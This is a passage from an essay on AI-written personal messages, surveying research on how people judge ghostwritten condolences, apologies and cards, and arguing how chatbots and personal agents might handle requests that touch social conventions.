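The friend in the first section had to open a chatbot, describe the garden and copy out the result. Newer products remove most of these steps. On 28 August 2026, Charlie told listeners of a Canadian radio station that ChatGPT could now send texts through Apple Messages (*CHATGPT CAN NOW SEND TEXTS FOR YOU... WHAT COULD GO WRONG?*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced Dots, personal agents that work continuously on a user's behalf.

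OpenAI's dots are always-on AI agents, each with its own computer in the cloud (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Their tasks include scheduling meetings and arranging travel (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). A dot reads the apps its owner has connected and looks for ways to help before the owner asks (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot detected this, wrote the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Reynar's company sells a rival kind of assistant, but he takes these details from OpenAI's own announcement.

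*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by December, subscribers paying $20 a month could have a dot, OpenAI's agent, which could send email from their accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026).

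People don't mind whether a person or an agent remembered an invoice, but an agent could handle a birthday or a bereavement in the same way. It would see the news in the owner's inbox, draft a kind message and ask the owner to approve it with a tap. Hancock and colleagues foresaw this in 2020, describing software that sends birthday wishes unprompted. OpenAI calls a dot "an extension of you", which would make its greetings the owner's own. Battisti would disagree, because the owner has not done the thinking that the greeting expresses.

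Agents also threaten attentiveness more directly than chatbots do. Someone whose agent sorts, summarises and answers their mail may not even see that a friend has written, whereas pasting the friend's message into ChatGPT at least requires noticing that it came. There are no published figures yet on how often people let agents handle personal messages, and accounts opened in a product's first weeks are weak evidence of lasting habits.

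### What people say is acceptable

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, surveyed representative samples in Britain and the United States about AI that alters a person's text, voice or appearance on video. The 477 British participants rated both open and secret use from 1 to 5, giving open use an average of 3.41 and secret use 2.72. People therefore did care about secrecy when they compared the two.

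Each of the 765 Americans considered only one kind of use, open or secret, and only one kind of user, themselves or other people. This time, secrecy made hardly any difference to how acceptable they found the use (57 out of 100 for open use and 54 for secret use). Those asked about other people found it slightly more acceptable than those asked about themselves did (58 compared with 53).

Americans did expect others to use such tools more than they would themselves. On average, they rated the likelihood at 40 out of 100 for themselves and 71 for other people. They also evidently thought that they would act on their scruples and that others largely would not. Each additional 10 points of acceptability went with about 8 more points of expected likelihood for participants' own use, but only 3 more for other people's use.

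Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use of AI. In a representative sample, the average answers for "me" and "others" should be about equal if everyone judges correctly. But people may instead have understated their own future use. The wording may also matter, since it is true that "others" will use a tool even if only some of them do. Whatever the explanation, this belief makes a convention of writing for oneself harder to sustain, because anyone who thinks most people have already given it up has less reason to keep doing it.

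How acceptable people find AI use depends heavily on the task. *What if I Use Help for This?* (Wei, Kang and Liu, 2023) reports a survey of 114 Americans about 25 things that friends do for each other. Respondents rated how much sincerity each required, how subjective it was, and how inappropriate it would be for a friend to get help with it from AI or from strangers online.

| Activity | Help from AI inappropriate (1–7) | Help from people online inappropriate (1–7) |
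|---|---|---|
| Recommending a romantic partner | 5.55 | 5.82 |
| Writing supportive messages in a time of need | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Writing a birthday card | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Writing a letter of gratitude | 3.90 | 3.37 |
| Recommending a news story | 2.85 | 2.62 |

The more sincerity an activity needed, the less people liked outside help with it. Inappropriateness ratings rose by about 1.5 points from the bottom of the sincerity scale to the top, equally for AI and human help. Ratings of the two kinds of help were also closely correlated (0.81). Like the participants who judged Taylor's assisted replies, these people seem to have objected mainly to the friend handing over the task, whether to AI or to another person.

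Sincerity and subjectivity together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in the answers, so much of the disagreement had other causes. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, which may be why a letter of gratitude was rated more open to AI help than a birthday card. The survey appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when most participants would have had to imagine what AI help was like.

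More recent national polls cover broader questions. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected AI to improve it. Someone can make the gloomier forecast about society and still ask a chatbot to improve a text to her sister.

### A mother's advice and a husband's cards

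For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with someone in their lives. Most said they would take it as a sign of effort if another person asked AI for advice on dealing with them. When one woman discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her, she was so touched that she nearly cried.

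A few disagreed. One said that a friend who used AI would be taking a shortcut to knowing her, even though she had used it herself. Another sometimes felt as if her partner were dating the AI.

These reactions were to AI's advice. In close relationships, the same interviewees generally disliked letting AI supply the wording, which they found machine-like. They preferred to take an idea from it and put it in their own words. At work, they were happy to send what it wrote. Their habits match Battisti's distinction between a friend who helps Jamie understand the quarrel and one who dictates the apology.

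A chatbot's advice can even help people be more attentive to each other. One participant, who is blind, was heartbroken when his parents would not let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and thought they saw him as a burden. A chatbot suggested that they feared the grief and the crowd would be too much for him. He became more willing to talk to them, and he said it brought the family closer. The suggestion could only be a guess about their motives, and a wrong guess, however kind, might have left him misunderstanding them in a new way.

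*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) draws on 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026 about AI in romantic relationships, including 62 accounts by people who had used it and 26 by partners on the receiving end. Users often called the chatbot a translator. They said they already felt sorry and needed words that would not make things worse. Wang and Luppi describe this as separating the work of having a feeling from the work of articulating it, and handing over only the articulation.

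Many partners did not accept the division. One woman found that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he gave her and for months of apologies. The most popular reply to her post said that the lying would be worse than the use of AI. Another woman felt "tricked and betrayed" when she learned that AI had generated her partner's sympathetic answers to things she had confided. When users admitted using AI, bad reactions far outnumbered good ones, though one wife decided that her husband had gone to ChatGPT because he cared. Another couple used ChatGPT openly, turning on its voice mode together during a recurring argument about chores and having it explain each of them to the other.

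The results of these two studies don't directly conflict, because the studies covered different uses of AI and drew on different groups of people. The interviewees in the first mostly imagined a partner asking AI for advice, while the angry partners in the second had discovered months of ghostwriting. Everyone in the first study used AI for such purposes, and the second drew partly on forums where people go to complain, with search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me". Neither study can show how common either reaction is. Culture may also contribute to the difference. Wang and Luppi note that the demand to express feelings in one's own words belongs to a particular, largely English-speaking idea of intimacy.

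Together, these findings suggest that people tend to accept a friend using AI to understand them better, but not letting it speak for him while they believe the words are his own. In the first case, the friend is paying them more attention, which they often welcome once they know. In the second, they are getting less from him than they think.

### Vanderbilt, Google and the arguments of November 2026

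A public dispute can show whether a wider group stands behind a complaint, which a private quarrel seldom does. After the shooting at Michigan State University in February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt's Peabody College emailed students, urging them to look after one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT with the text. Students were appalled, and one spoke of a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. An associate dean apologised within about a day, calling the use of ChatGPT poor judgment, and two administrators stepped back from their duties while the college reviewed what had happened.

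The students must have known that officials rarely draft such emails alone. They seem to have been angry that perhaps nobody had thought about the dead before telling everyone else to care. The complaint about Rumsfeld's signature machine was similar. The office was caught only because the last line of its email disclosed how it was written, so other administrators could have learned either to write their own messages or to leave out that line.

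Google met similar criticism for an advertisement it ran during the 2024 Paris Olympics. In "Dear Sydney", a father asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Critics said a child's letter is worth having because the child wrote it, spelling mistakes included. Google stopped running the advertisement during the Olympics but said it had tested well with viewers beforehand.

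If ordinary viewers liked the advertisement, the norm may belong mainly to columnists and people who post about advertisements. Or viewers may also hold the norm but not have noticed the breach until someone described it, just as readers of AI-written messages rarely think about AI until a researcher brings it up. Both reports describe people enforcing a norm and an organisation giving way. But withdrawing an advertisement is an easy concession, and neither episode shows how many people hold the norm.

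By November 2026, people were also debating AI use within families. In a Jesuit magazine article, *Please don't use A.I. to text your family*, Wysocki (2026) wrote that the choice is about what we value in being human as well as convenience. Later that month, the singer Alanis Morissette told an interviewer that she had asked ChatGPT what she might say to her children when they were having a hard time one Christmas. In *Spicy Autocorrect Is Bullshit*, the newsletter writer alwayscoffee replied that a parent's job is to be there and listen, and that even the wrong words are good enough.

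Morissette's use of a chatbot looks much like that of the mother whose daughter nearly cried with gratitude, since both women wanted to reach their children. The daughter could see her mother's efforts, but the newsletter writer judged Morissette, a stranger, from a few lines of an interview. The opinion of Morissette's children would be better evidence of whether she had let them down.

A similar dispute arises in workplaces. The Canadian writer Bianca Wylie argues in *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime) that colleagues often offend each other with AI without breaking any rule, because they have not agreed on what is polite. She thinks they should work this out among themselves and not leave it to a few technology companies. She was also advertising a workshop on the subject. If she is right, many offices do not yet have a norm for people to break, and colleagues are guessing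 differently at what it will be.

### Private use and public disapproval

At work, what people do with AI and what they find acceptable seem to be coming into line. Employers give cover letters less weight without much indignation, and the young people Wan and Hwang interviewed think it normal to send a manager a message worded by AI. In close relationships, what people do differs from what they accept. They use AI for apologies and love letters, hide it, and object when someone does it to them.

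ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes a purple "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai has set up more than a dozen times in American cities, inviting passers-by to write down an AI secret. "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend," one wrote. "Every text." A box labelled for confessions will attract people who feel guilty, so its contents don't show how most users feel.

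Danielle Hass, a consumer researcher quoted in the same article, has better evidence. She asked people how they would feel about using AI for personal messages, and those who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who had not. They felt they were being dishonest. If familiarity weakened the norm, experienced users should feel less guilt. But she compared different people at one time, and those who had used AI before may not have used it to write love letters.

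Secret use is therefore weaker evidence that people are abandoning a norm than it first appears. People hide what they expect others to criticise, and those who feel guilty accept at least some of the criticism. On Valentini's view, the duty itself depends on people really accepting the norm. Someone who is ashamed of sending an AI-written apology may well accept the norm but fail to live up to it, in which case the commitment that supports the duty remains.

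AI use threatens the convention more than the norm. Lewis's conditions for a convention require people to expect one another to conform, and most of the Americans whom Purcell and colleagues surveyed expected others to use AI, whatever they thought of it. Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment suggests that people tend to copy others whom they see breaking a rule that they all profess. Private use could then keep growing while people continued to disapprove of it publicly, until they resembled Gilbert's circle of friends, who believe they should write thank-you notes but rarely do.

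How long that could last depends on whether users start to speak openly about using AI. The article's experts already accept AI for people with dyslexia and for couples who do not share a first language, and Morissette evidently saw nothing to hide. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, expects norms to form about which uses are appropriate. For now, she suggests that users ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling the other person, a test that the mother passes but the husband with the cards does not.

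On this evidence, the norm will most likely narrow. People may stop expecting each other to write every word without help, as they stopped expecting handwriting, but still blame someone who passes off as their own an apology they did not think through. This judgment is based on one-time surveys, interviews with users and online complaints. Nobody has yet asked the same people about the same messages year after year, and personal agents reached ordinary subscribers too recently to have affected any of the answers.

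## Arguments over whether AI models should conserve conventions

When a man asks a chatbot for a condolence note, it might write the whole note, ask what he remembers about the dead man, or suggest that he try writing it himself. The company behind the chatbot influences which of these it does, and such choices will partly determine how far the norm against ghostwriting narrows. Some writers think models should uphold existing conventions unless there is a good reason to depart from them. Others want models to help people escape conventions that are unfair or out of date, and still others would leave the matter to each user.

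### Experience that no designer has

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues for a "moderately conservative" approach to the ethics of AI. He starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which each social setting has its own norms about who may share what information. Patients, for example, tell a therapist things they would not tell an employer. Such norms usually developed for good reasons, so Nissenbaum treats a technology that breaks one as suspect until somebody shows that it serves the setting's purposes better. Mussgnug applies the same presumption to other norms, including standards of diagnosis and evidence, which developers may depart from but must justify departing from.

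One of Mussgnug's examples is a mental health chatbot whose users confide in it as they would in a therapist, while the company passes their data to marketers. This violates the existing norm of confidentiality, so explaining what is wrong with it requires no new principle of AI ethics. He would hold general-purpose chatbots to the norms of each setting in which people use them, just as a person has to behave suitably at work in a bank, with friends and at church.

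His professional examples are easier cases than condolences. Codes of research ethics responded to known abuses, such as the experiments in Nazi concentration camps, so anyone who wants to change a rule can look up its purpose. Nobody recorded why friends write their own condolences, so although the presumption may still hold there, it is harder to tell what would overturn it.

People also know much about manners that they cannot put into words. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They cite research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned the private use of a national flag to clean a toilet, but ran out of reasons when questioned. A company that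 wrote a rulebook for condolences would probably leave out most of what matters. Its model might still follow many of the customs because it learned from human writing. Leibo and colleagues note that language models can already tell that a sweet wrapper is more likely to be rubbish than a phone is, which is common sense that earlier researchers expected to have to spell out for robots.

In "The Normativity of Tradition" (2010), Samuel Scheffler asks how the past could give anyone a reason to act. People have no reason to do something just because others used to do it, and if a tradition embodies good values, people could act on those values without the tradition. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, sets out Scheffler's answers to this dilemma. Traditions contain more experience than one person could gain in a lifetime. They establish conventions that benefit everyone, such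 as a shared day of rest, and save people from working out afresh what to do. They also give people a sense of belonging.

Kumar objects that some of these answers treat tradition as useful, whereas Scheffler thinks people value it for its own sake. This objection hardly matters to a company deciding how its model should treat condolences, since usefulness would be reason enough to conserve the custom. Kumar's stronger objection is that past experience helps only if it improves people's judgment now, and people keep facing situations without precedent. The custom of writing one's own condolences developed when the alternatives were copying a sample letter, sending a printed card or saying nothing, before anyone could get a fluent, personal note in seconds. It may reliably indicate what mourners want from a letter, but not which uses of a chatbot would provide it.

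### Reach, repair and standing

A model's habits reach far more people than any adviser's. A bad letter-writing manual misled only the people who bought it, but if one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked for a condolence note, its models would draft 1.2 million a week.

Mistakes on this scale may be hard to reverse. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn what to criticise by seeing what others criticise, so disapproval tends to reinforce itself. Tolerance presumably does too. If nobody minded AI-written condolences, children would never see them criticised, and anyone who wanted the old norm back would have to criticise friends who did not know they had done anything wrong. Conserving a custom unnecessarily is easier to reverse, because a company can change its model next month. This difference is a reason for caution, though caution also has disadvantages, mainly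 for people who find writing hard.

Nobody chose AI companies to reform manners, either. When a family or a circle of friends changes its own customs, its members can object. But conserving a custom also takes authority, because someone has to decide which custom to conserve. For example, a model that urged everyone to write from the heart in their own words would press a largely English-speaking ideal on families that have relied on scribes for generations.

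Leibo and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by giving up on a universal standard. They think a comedy writer's assistant should behave differently from a kindergarten teacher's, and that a model built to suit everyone ends up talking like a corporate customer service agent. They would prefer many AIs that communities can adapt. Their view draws on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. On this view, communities can differ, like the patches of a quilt, as long as things like laws, courts and habits of compromise hold them together.

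The patchwork picture preserves the stitching between communities but lets each community's conventions change. It works less well for letters, which often go from one community to another. Suppose the sender's colleagues all use chatbots for condolences and the bereaved woman's friends never do. Her expectations seem to matter more, since the note is for her, but the theory does not settle this, and two friends have no court to decide it for them.

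### Cohen's bias towards what already exists

Most of these arguments treat customs as useful. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that people also have some reason to keep the valuable things they have, even when something better could replace them. On this view, friends would have some reason to keep writing their own condolences even if chatbots comforted mourners slightly better.

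Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, finds in Cohen's work three grounds for the bias. People value particular things, such as a certain painting, and not only their beauty. They value some things because of a personal connection to them. They also need to accept some things as given. A man who was ready to exchange his wife for anyone slightly better would have misunderstood marriage.

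Scheffler found a gap in the first of these grounds: someone can value particular things without any bias towards those that already exist. He imagines a painter who cares about particular works, yet might destroy one of her own to make another that she knows will be worse. Quigley therefore bases the case on attachment. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, breaking an attachment hurts, and someone who is always looking for improvements will seldom be content. Attachment also fades gradually after a loss, which explains why people want to restore things lost only recently.

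If Quigley is right, the case for conserving handwritten or unaided letters weakens as the people attached to them die. The bereaved woman may have a claim that her great-grandchildren will not have. It is also hard to say how strong her claim is. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how far we should act on this truth when it conflicts with other truths. A designer can learn from Cohen that a small improvement may not justify discarding a custom, but he does not say how large the improvement would have to be.

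### Customs that cost some people more

Some conventions do not deserve this protection. Mussgnug accepts that AI may give people a timely chance to reconsider norms rooted in racism, sexism, class or colonial rule. Even Valentini, who thinks norms bind people, makes an exception for those that rest on morally impermissible commitments. Leibo and colleagues describe cases in which people's sense of what is appropriate does harm, and cite a 2017 study by Linda Babcock and others in which women volunteered for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, were asked to do them more often, and agreed more often when asked.

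Family correspondence is similar, since wives have often written for both sides of the family. Someone writing in a second language may spend an hour on a note that takes a native speaker ten minutes, and still sound curt. An autistic person may find the unwritten rules of condolence baffling. All these people have the same duty as everyone else, but fulfilling it takes them more time or effort. If a model told them to write unaided, it would help preserve an arrangement that suits fluent people with time to spare.

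Defenders of the custom can answer that unequal burdens are a reason to make exceptions or share the work before abolishing the custom. Etiquette has long excused clumsy grammar from grieving people and typed letters from people with arthritis. Delegating to a chatbot may also remove the work without achieving its purpose. If a husband has a chatbot write to his mother, his wife is spared the task, which is a real gain, but his mother may still not have heard from him.

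People who reform social conventions have often had to be rude. Until the 1960s, polite Swedes addressed many people by title and in the third person, roughly "Would the director like some coffee?", so they had to know everyone's rank. In 1967 Bror Rexed, the new head of Sweden's national medical board, told his staff that he would call them all *du*, the familiar word for "you". Swedish usage was already moving that way, and soon almost everyone used *du* with almost everyone else. An AI assistant trained on Swedish letters from before 1965 might have corrected this use of *du* as a mistake.

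But Rexed announced what he was doing, and his staff could object. Someone who secretly sends AI-written condolences relies on the convention that people write their own, rather than challenging it. The history of reform therefore supports letting people break conventions openly much more than it supports helping them pretend to conform.

### Assistants that hold people to the past

A model could also slow moral change without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based on the past. The user's values move towards whatever suits current circumstances, but also towards the assistant's slightly outdated estimate. If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user ends up behind them by this many steps:

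(α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here w is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant influences its user, and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate of her. In the simulations, w is normally 0.05, and α and λ are both 0.1. With these values the user is 40 steps behind her circumstances, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. She may not notice, because the assistant is only 10 steps behind her and so seems to understand her, and she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

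In another version of the model, circumstances partly follow what people already value, as customs do. Assistants then slow change in the whole society as well as in its members, an effect that Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, society changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce, even without assistants. With assistants, on the usual settings, that fraction falls to a third.

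Companies could reduce the problem by making assistants update faster. If λ rises to 0.5, the user is only 24 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening an assistant's influence whenever its user falls out of step with her circumstances, but somebody would have to know which values suit those circumstances. The model is built on the assumption that there is a best set of values at every moment and that lagging behind it is a loss. But if society were drifting towards a state in which nobody listened to anyone, lagging behind would be good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a social process can be morally necessary. The strength of the assistant's influence is also assumed in the simulation rather than measured.

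Evidence from real users is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and found losses in the diversity of concepts that coincided with the release of new model versions. It concludes that this partly supports the hypothesis. However, it measured the diversity of ideas in general, not of manners, and conventions can become less varied while still changing. People who all learned their condolences from one model, for example, might quickly adopt the same new custom.

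### Leaving manners to users

The case for leaving conventions to users starts with the model's limited knowledge of their circumstances. A man who asks for a condolence note may already have torn up three drafts. He may have had a stroke, or know that the widow dislikes long letters. Even if he is just lazy, he has the right to neglect the friendship. A model that told him to write the note himself would be treating a competent adult as a child.

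But individually reasonable choices can together destroy something everyone values, as they did for the two friends who each preferred not to write. The damage can be greater in a larger group. Suppose each of ten friends can save 2 units of effort by switching to a chatbot, but each switch makes letters within the group worth 0.5 units less to each of the other nine. Once all ten have switched, each has saved 2 units and lost 4.5.

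A restriction that prevented this would protect each friend from the other nine's choices rather than his own, so it would not be paternalistic. Speed limits have the same kind of justification, but they are set by governments that drivers can vote out, and the friends have no vote in an AI company. The example also assumes that everyone values unaided letters. If half the group dreaded writing them, the switch might leave most people better off.

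Perhaps users could solve the problem themselves by choosing a model that holds them to the custom. Ao and Wu (2026) analyse a general version of this idea in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their game, two strangers each either cooperate or cheat. Some players are selfish, while others, the conditional cooperators, prefer to cooperate if they expect the other player to. Players can't see each other's type. Either player may act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and the other player sees this choice.

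In an illustrative example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With moral AI, some cooperation is possible once they exceed a sixth. If they make up 30 per cent, about half of them use the AI, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with those users.

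Selfish people respond by cheating them. The average material payoff is now about 1.6 for selfish people and 1.1 for conditional cooperators, whereas everyone would have received 1 without the AI. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when they bring higher material payoffs. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more.

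The idea works somewhat better among friends than among these strangers, because friends know one another and can stop writing to someone who never writes back. When Ao and Wu let players refuse to deal with people who use unconstrained AI, one possible result is that everyone adopts the moral AI and the selfish lose their advantage, although other results still favour the selfish. But the reader of a letter usually cannot see which AI the sender used, if any, and in the model a commitment has less effect when others may not see it. The analysis is purely theoretical, and the change in preferences it describes might take generations. It still gives a reason not to assume that people who want to keep a custom can do so simply by buying the right product.

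### Whether any default is neutral

A company may not be able to stay out of the argument by having its model simply do what users ask, because requests are often vague. "Help me write to Ann, her father died" could be a request for a finished note or for advice, and many people will accept whichever the model offers.

Research on other decisions shows how much defaults can matter. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed in. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 per cent agreed. A model could therefore ask users what they want instead of guessing, but asking can influence them too. A user who was asked every time whether he would rather write the note himself might reasonably take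 the question as a hint that he should.

Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar result for values. In their model, assistants that follow their users' past values slow changes in those values. In an extension of the model, assistants that follow values chosen by the developer move different groups' values towards the same centre, even when the groups have little contact. Only an assistant with no influence would leave its users' values as they would have been without it.

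Political philosophers faced this problem when they asked whether a state can be neutral between ways of life. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was impossible, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier than others, but a government can still aim not to favour one of them. An AI company could be neutral in the same limited sense if it chose its defaults for reasons acceptable both to people who write their own letters and to people who have a chatbot write them, and if it made drafts and advice equally easy to get. Those defaults would still be a policy about conventions, so a company can "leave it to users" only in the sense of letting them override the default without having to argue for it.

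### The form of a custom and its purpose

Confucius drew a useful distinction between changes that affect only a ritual's form and changes that affect what it expresses. The rules of his day called for a ceremonial cap of linen, but people had begun to wear silk because it was more economical, and he went along with them. The rules also required visitors to bow before climbing the steps to the hall. People had begun to bow at the top instead, which he considered arrogant, so he continued to bow at the bottom.

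Kramm (2023) makes a related distinction between reaffirming a tradition and consulting it. People reaffirm a tradition when they maintain it for its practical value. They consult it when they look in it for ideas that help with a problem, and may then do something new. Someone who reaffirmed the custom of writing condolence letters would insist that the sender compose the letter alone. Someone who consulted it might conclude that mourners want to hear from a person who has thought about them and the dead. A person writing in a second language could meet that wish with a chatbot's help, while a fluent writer who copied one of his own old letters might not.

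Distinguishing a convention's form from its purpose removes much of the conflict between conserving and reforming. Most of the unfair burdens come from the form, such as the demand for fluent, unaided prose, while the duties of attentiveness, sincerity and acknowledgment mostly concern the purpose. The people who objected to the husband's AI-written cards and those who welcomed the mother's request for advice could be defending the same purpose.

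But this separation depends on knowing what a custom is for, and according to the argument from accumulated experience, designers often don't know. A company might decide that condolences exist to comfort people, measure comfort, and build a model that provides more of it, when part of the point was to make the writer stop and think. The danger is greater with customs that nobody can explain. Mourners can describe the purposes of condolences fairly well, which gives companies a reason to ask them.

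Some purposes are also lost when the form changes, as the comparison with chess suggested. The bereaved woman put her friend's note in a drawer because she wanted to keep it. If he had visited her instead, he might have shown more care and comforted her more, but she would have had no note to keep.

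## What conserving a convention would mean in a model's behaviour

Suppose a man types into a chatbot, "Write a condolence note to my friend Ann. Her father died on Tuesday." He and Ann have been close for twenty years. The chatbot could write the note. It could also ask him for a memory of Ann's father, coach him through a draft of his own, write the note and suggest that he admit he had help, or refuse. A company that wants to conserve the custom of writing one's own condolences has to decide which of these responses would help conserve it.

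### Five answers to one request

If the chatbot writes the note at once, the man spends about a minute and Ann hears from him today. This protects none of the three duties, although he can still be sincere if he reads the draft carefully and sends it only if he means it. The chatbot can make that easier by leaving out claims he has not made, such as "I have been thinking of you all week", which takes him no extra time. If every model wrote such notes on request, the result would be much like the signalling example, in which nearly everyone sends a note, a note is little evidence that the sender cares, and not sending one looks like strong evidence that a person doesn't.

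If the chatbot asks "What do you remember about him?", the man spends perhaps two minutes more on the note. He has to think about Ann's father to answer, so the question mainly protects personal acknowledgment. It also helps with sincerity, because at least one thing in the note is his own. (If he never met her father, the chatbot could ask about Ann.) If every model asked, mourners might come to look for the memory and ignore the prose around it, which would replace the old convention with a new one. For that to work, a chatbot that keeps a record of past conversations would have to avoid supplying the details about the garden from that record.

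A chatbot that coaches would have him write a few sentences himself, then tell him where they sound stiff or where he has started talking about his own bereavements. He does the thinking and finds the words, so coaching protects sincerity and acknowledgment better than the other kinds of help. If he were answering a letter from Ann, it could also protect attentiveness by pointing out a question he had missed. But writing this way might take him twenty minutes, and much longer if he has dyslexia or is writing in a second language. If every model only coached, the custom of writing one's own notes would largely survive, but some people would give up halfway and Ann would hear from fewer friends.

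Suggesting disclosure protects only one part of sincerity, by keeping Ann from believing that he found the words himself. It doesn't make him think about her more than he otherwise would. He also bears the disclosure penalty alone if other people's chatbots don't suggest it. If every model did, unlabelled notes would regain some of their value, depending on how many users kept the line in. Suppose chatbots write 60 of every 100 notes. If nobody discloses, an unlabelled note has a 40 per cent chance of being the sender's own work. If half the chatbot users disclose, 40 of the 70 unlabelled notes are the sender's own, or 57 per cent. The users with most to hide would presumably be the first to delete the line. An explanation of how the note was written is also awkward in a message of condolence.

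Declining is probably the worst way to conserve the custom, though it looks like the most faithful. The man may write a note himself and fulfil his duty with some effort, but he may equally buy a printed card, use another company's chatbot, or send nothing. A model that declines also treats someone who has torn up three drafts the same as someone who can't be bothered. If every model declined, the convention would recover most of its old force, but it would again be unfair to people who find writing hard. As long as one popular model still wrote the notes, refusals would mainly inconvenience people who were unwilling to try another model.

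For a close friend, the best default seems to be to ask for a memory and then do what the user wants. Of the five defaults, it is the least burdensome one that makes him think about the dead man at all. If he answers "just write it", the chatbot should write it and not ask again. Asking "What do you remember about him?" would improve the note whatever the user's reasons for wanting help, but asking "Are you sure you don't want to write this yourself?" would be passing judgment on him.

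### What PeerPen's users felt they had written

Drafting and coaching also feel different to the person being helped, and there is some evidence about how. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool for people who answer strangers' posts in online mental health communities. Many members of these communities want to reply but don't, because they cannot find the words or fear making things worse. The tool could draft a whole reply from the original post, or suggest improvements to a reply the user had already written. It showed each improvement separately, with the old and new wording, and the user could accept, reject or edit it.

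Fifteen people used the tool to answer real posts and then described the experience in interviews. They found replying less of a burden and felt more confident about it, but they did not want the AI to take over as author. Their sense of owning a reply depended partly on how much of the text the AI had supplied, but also on whether the intention behind the reply was still theirs and whether they had decided how to express it. This suggests that a man who tells a chatbot about the garden and rejects two of its drafts will feel more strongly that the note is his than a man who approves the first draft he sees, even if the chatbot typed every word of both.

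Ann need not agree with him. The interviews covered only the people giving support, and a writer's sense of ownership is poor evidence of what the reader got. Fifteen people replying to strangers are also weak evidence for a policy about old friends. Still, the finding gives designers a reason to have the model ask the question before drafting, because once a complete note is on the screen, the user shifts from writing to checking.

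Participants in the PeerPen study raised another worry, which Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover. If such a tool became widely available, readers might doubt every reply, even those written without it. Zhu and Molnar's readers thought far worse of a sender when they knew a chatbot had written his email. If readers thought it equally likely that he or a chatbot had written it, and averaged the two impressions, their opinion of a sender who wrote unaided would fall by half that difference. This assumes that readers will still mind chatbot use as much as they did in 2024, and the PeerPen participants were only predicting spillover.

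A chatbot that coaches does not prevent this. Ann cannot tell a coached note from a generated one, so coaching benefits her only through what her friend thinks and feels while he writes.

### A colleague's figures and a friend's unread message

Now suppose the man asks for a note thanking a colleague, Priya, for sending the quarterly figures. The chatbot should just write two sentences. Priya wants to know that the figures arrived and that he isn't annoyed. Asking him for a personal memory to include, or coaching him through the note, would waste his time to protect something neither of them values. If every model wrote these notes, work thank-yous would become a formula, like "Dear" at the start of a letter, and people would lose very little.

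Research on relationships helps explain the difference. Reinecke and Earp describe four functions that people expect relationships to serve, to varying degrees: care, transaction (keeping a fair account of benefits), hierarchy, and mating. In an earlier study, a representative sample of Americans judged that siblings should care for each other a great deal and hardly keep accounts at all. They expected less care, and more transaction and hierarchy, between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted what other people would condemn. Failing to meet someone's emotional needs seemed worse in relationships where people expected more care, such as friendship.

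So a model should consider the relationship before the type of message. An office setting is only a rough guide. If Priya had covered the man's work for a month while his wife was ill, his thanks would be more like the note to Ann, and a question about what Priya had done would be appropriate.

An agent that answers friends' messages unprompted needs yet another policy. Suppose Ann herself writes to tell the man that her father has died, and the agent that reads his mail sends a kind reply within seconds. He finds out on Friday from a summary. He had not attended to Ann, however kind the reply was, and asking him to approve a finished draft with one tap would only partly fix that.

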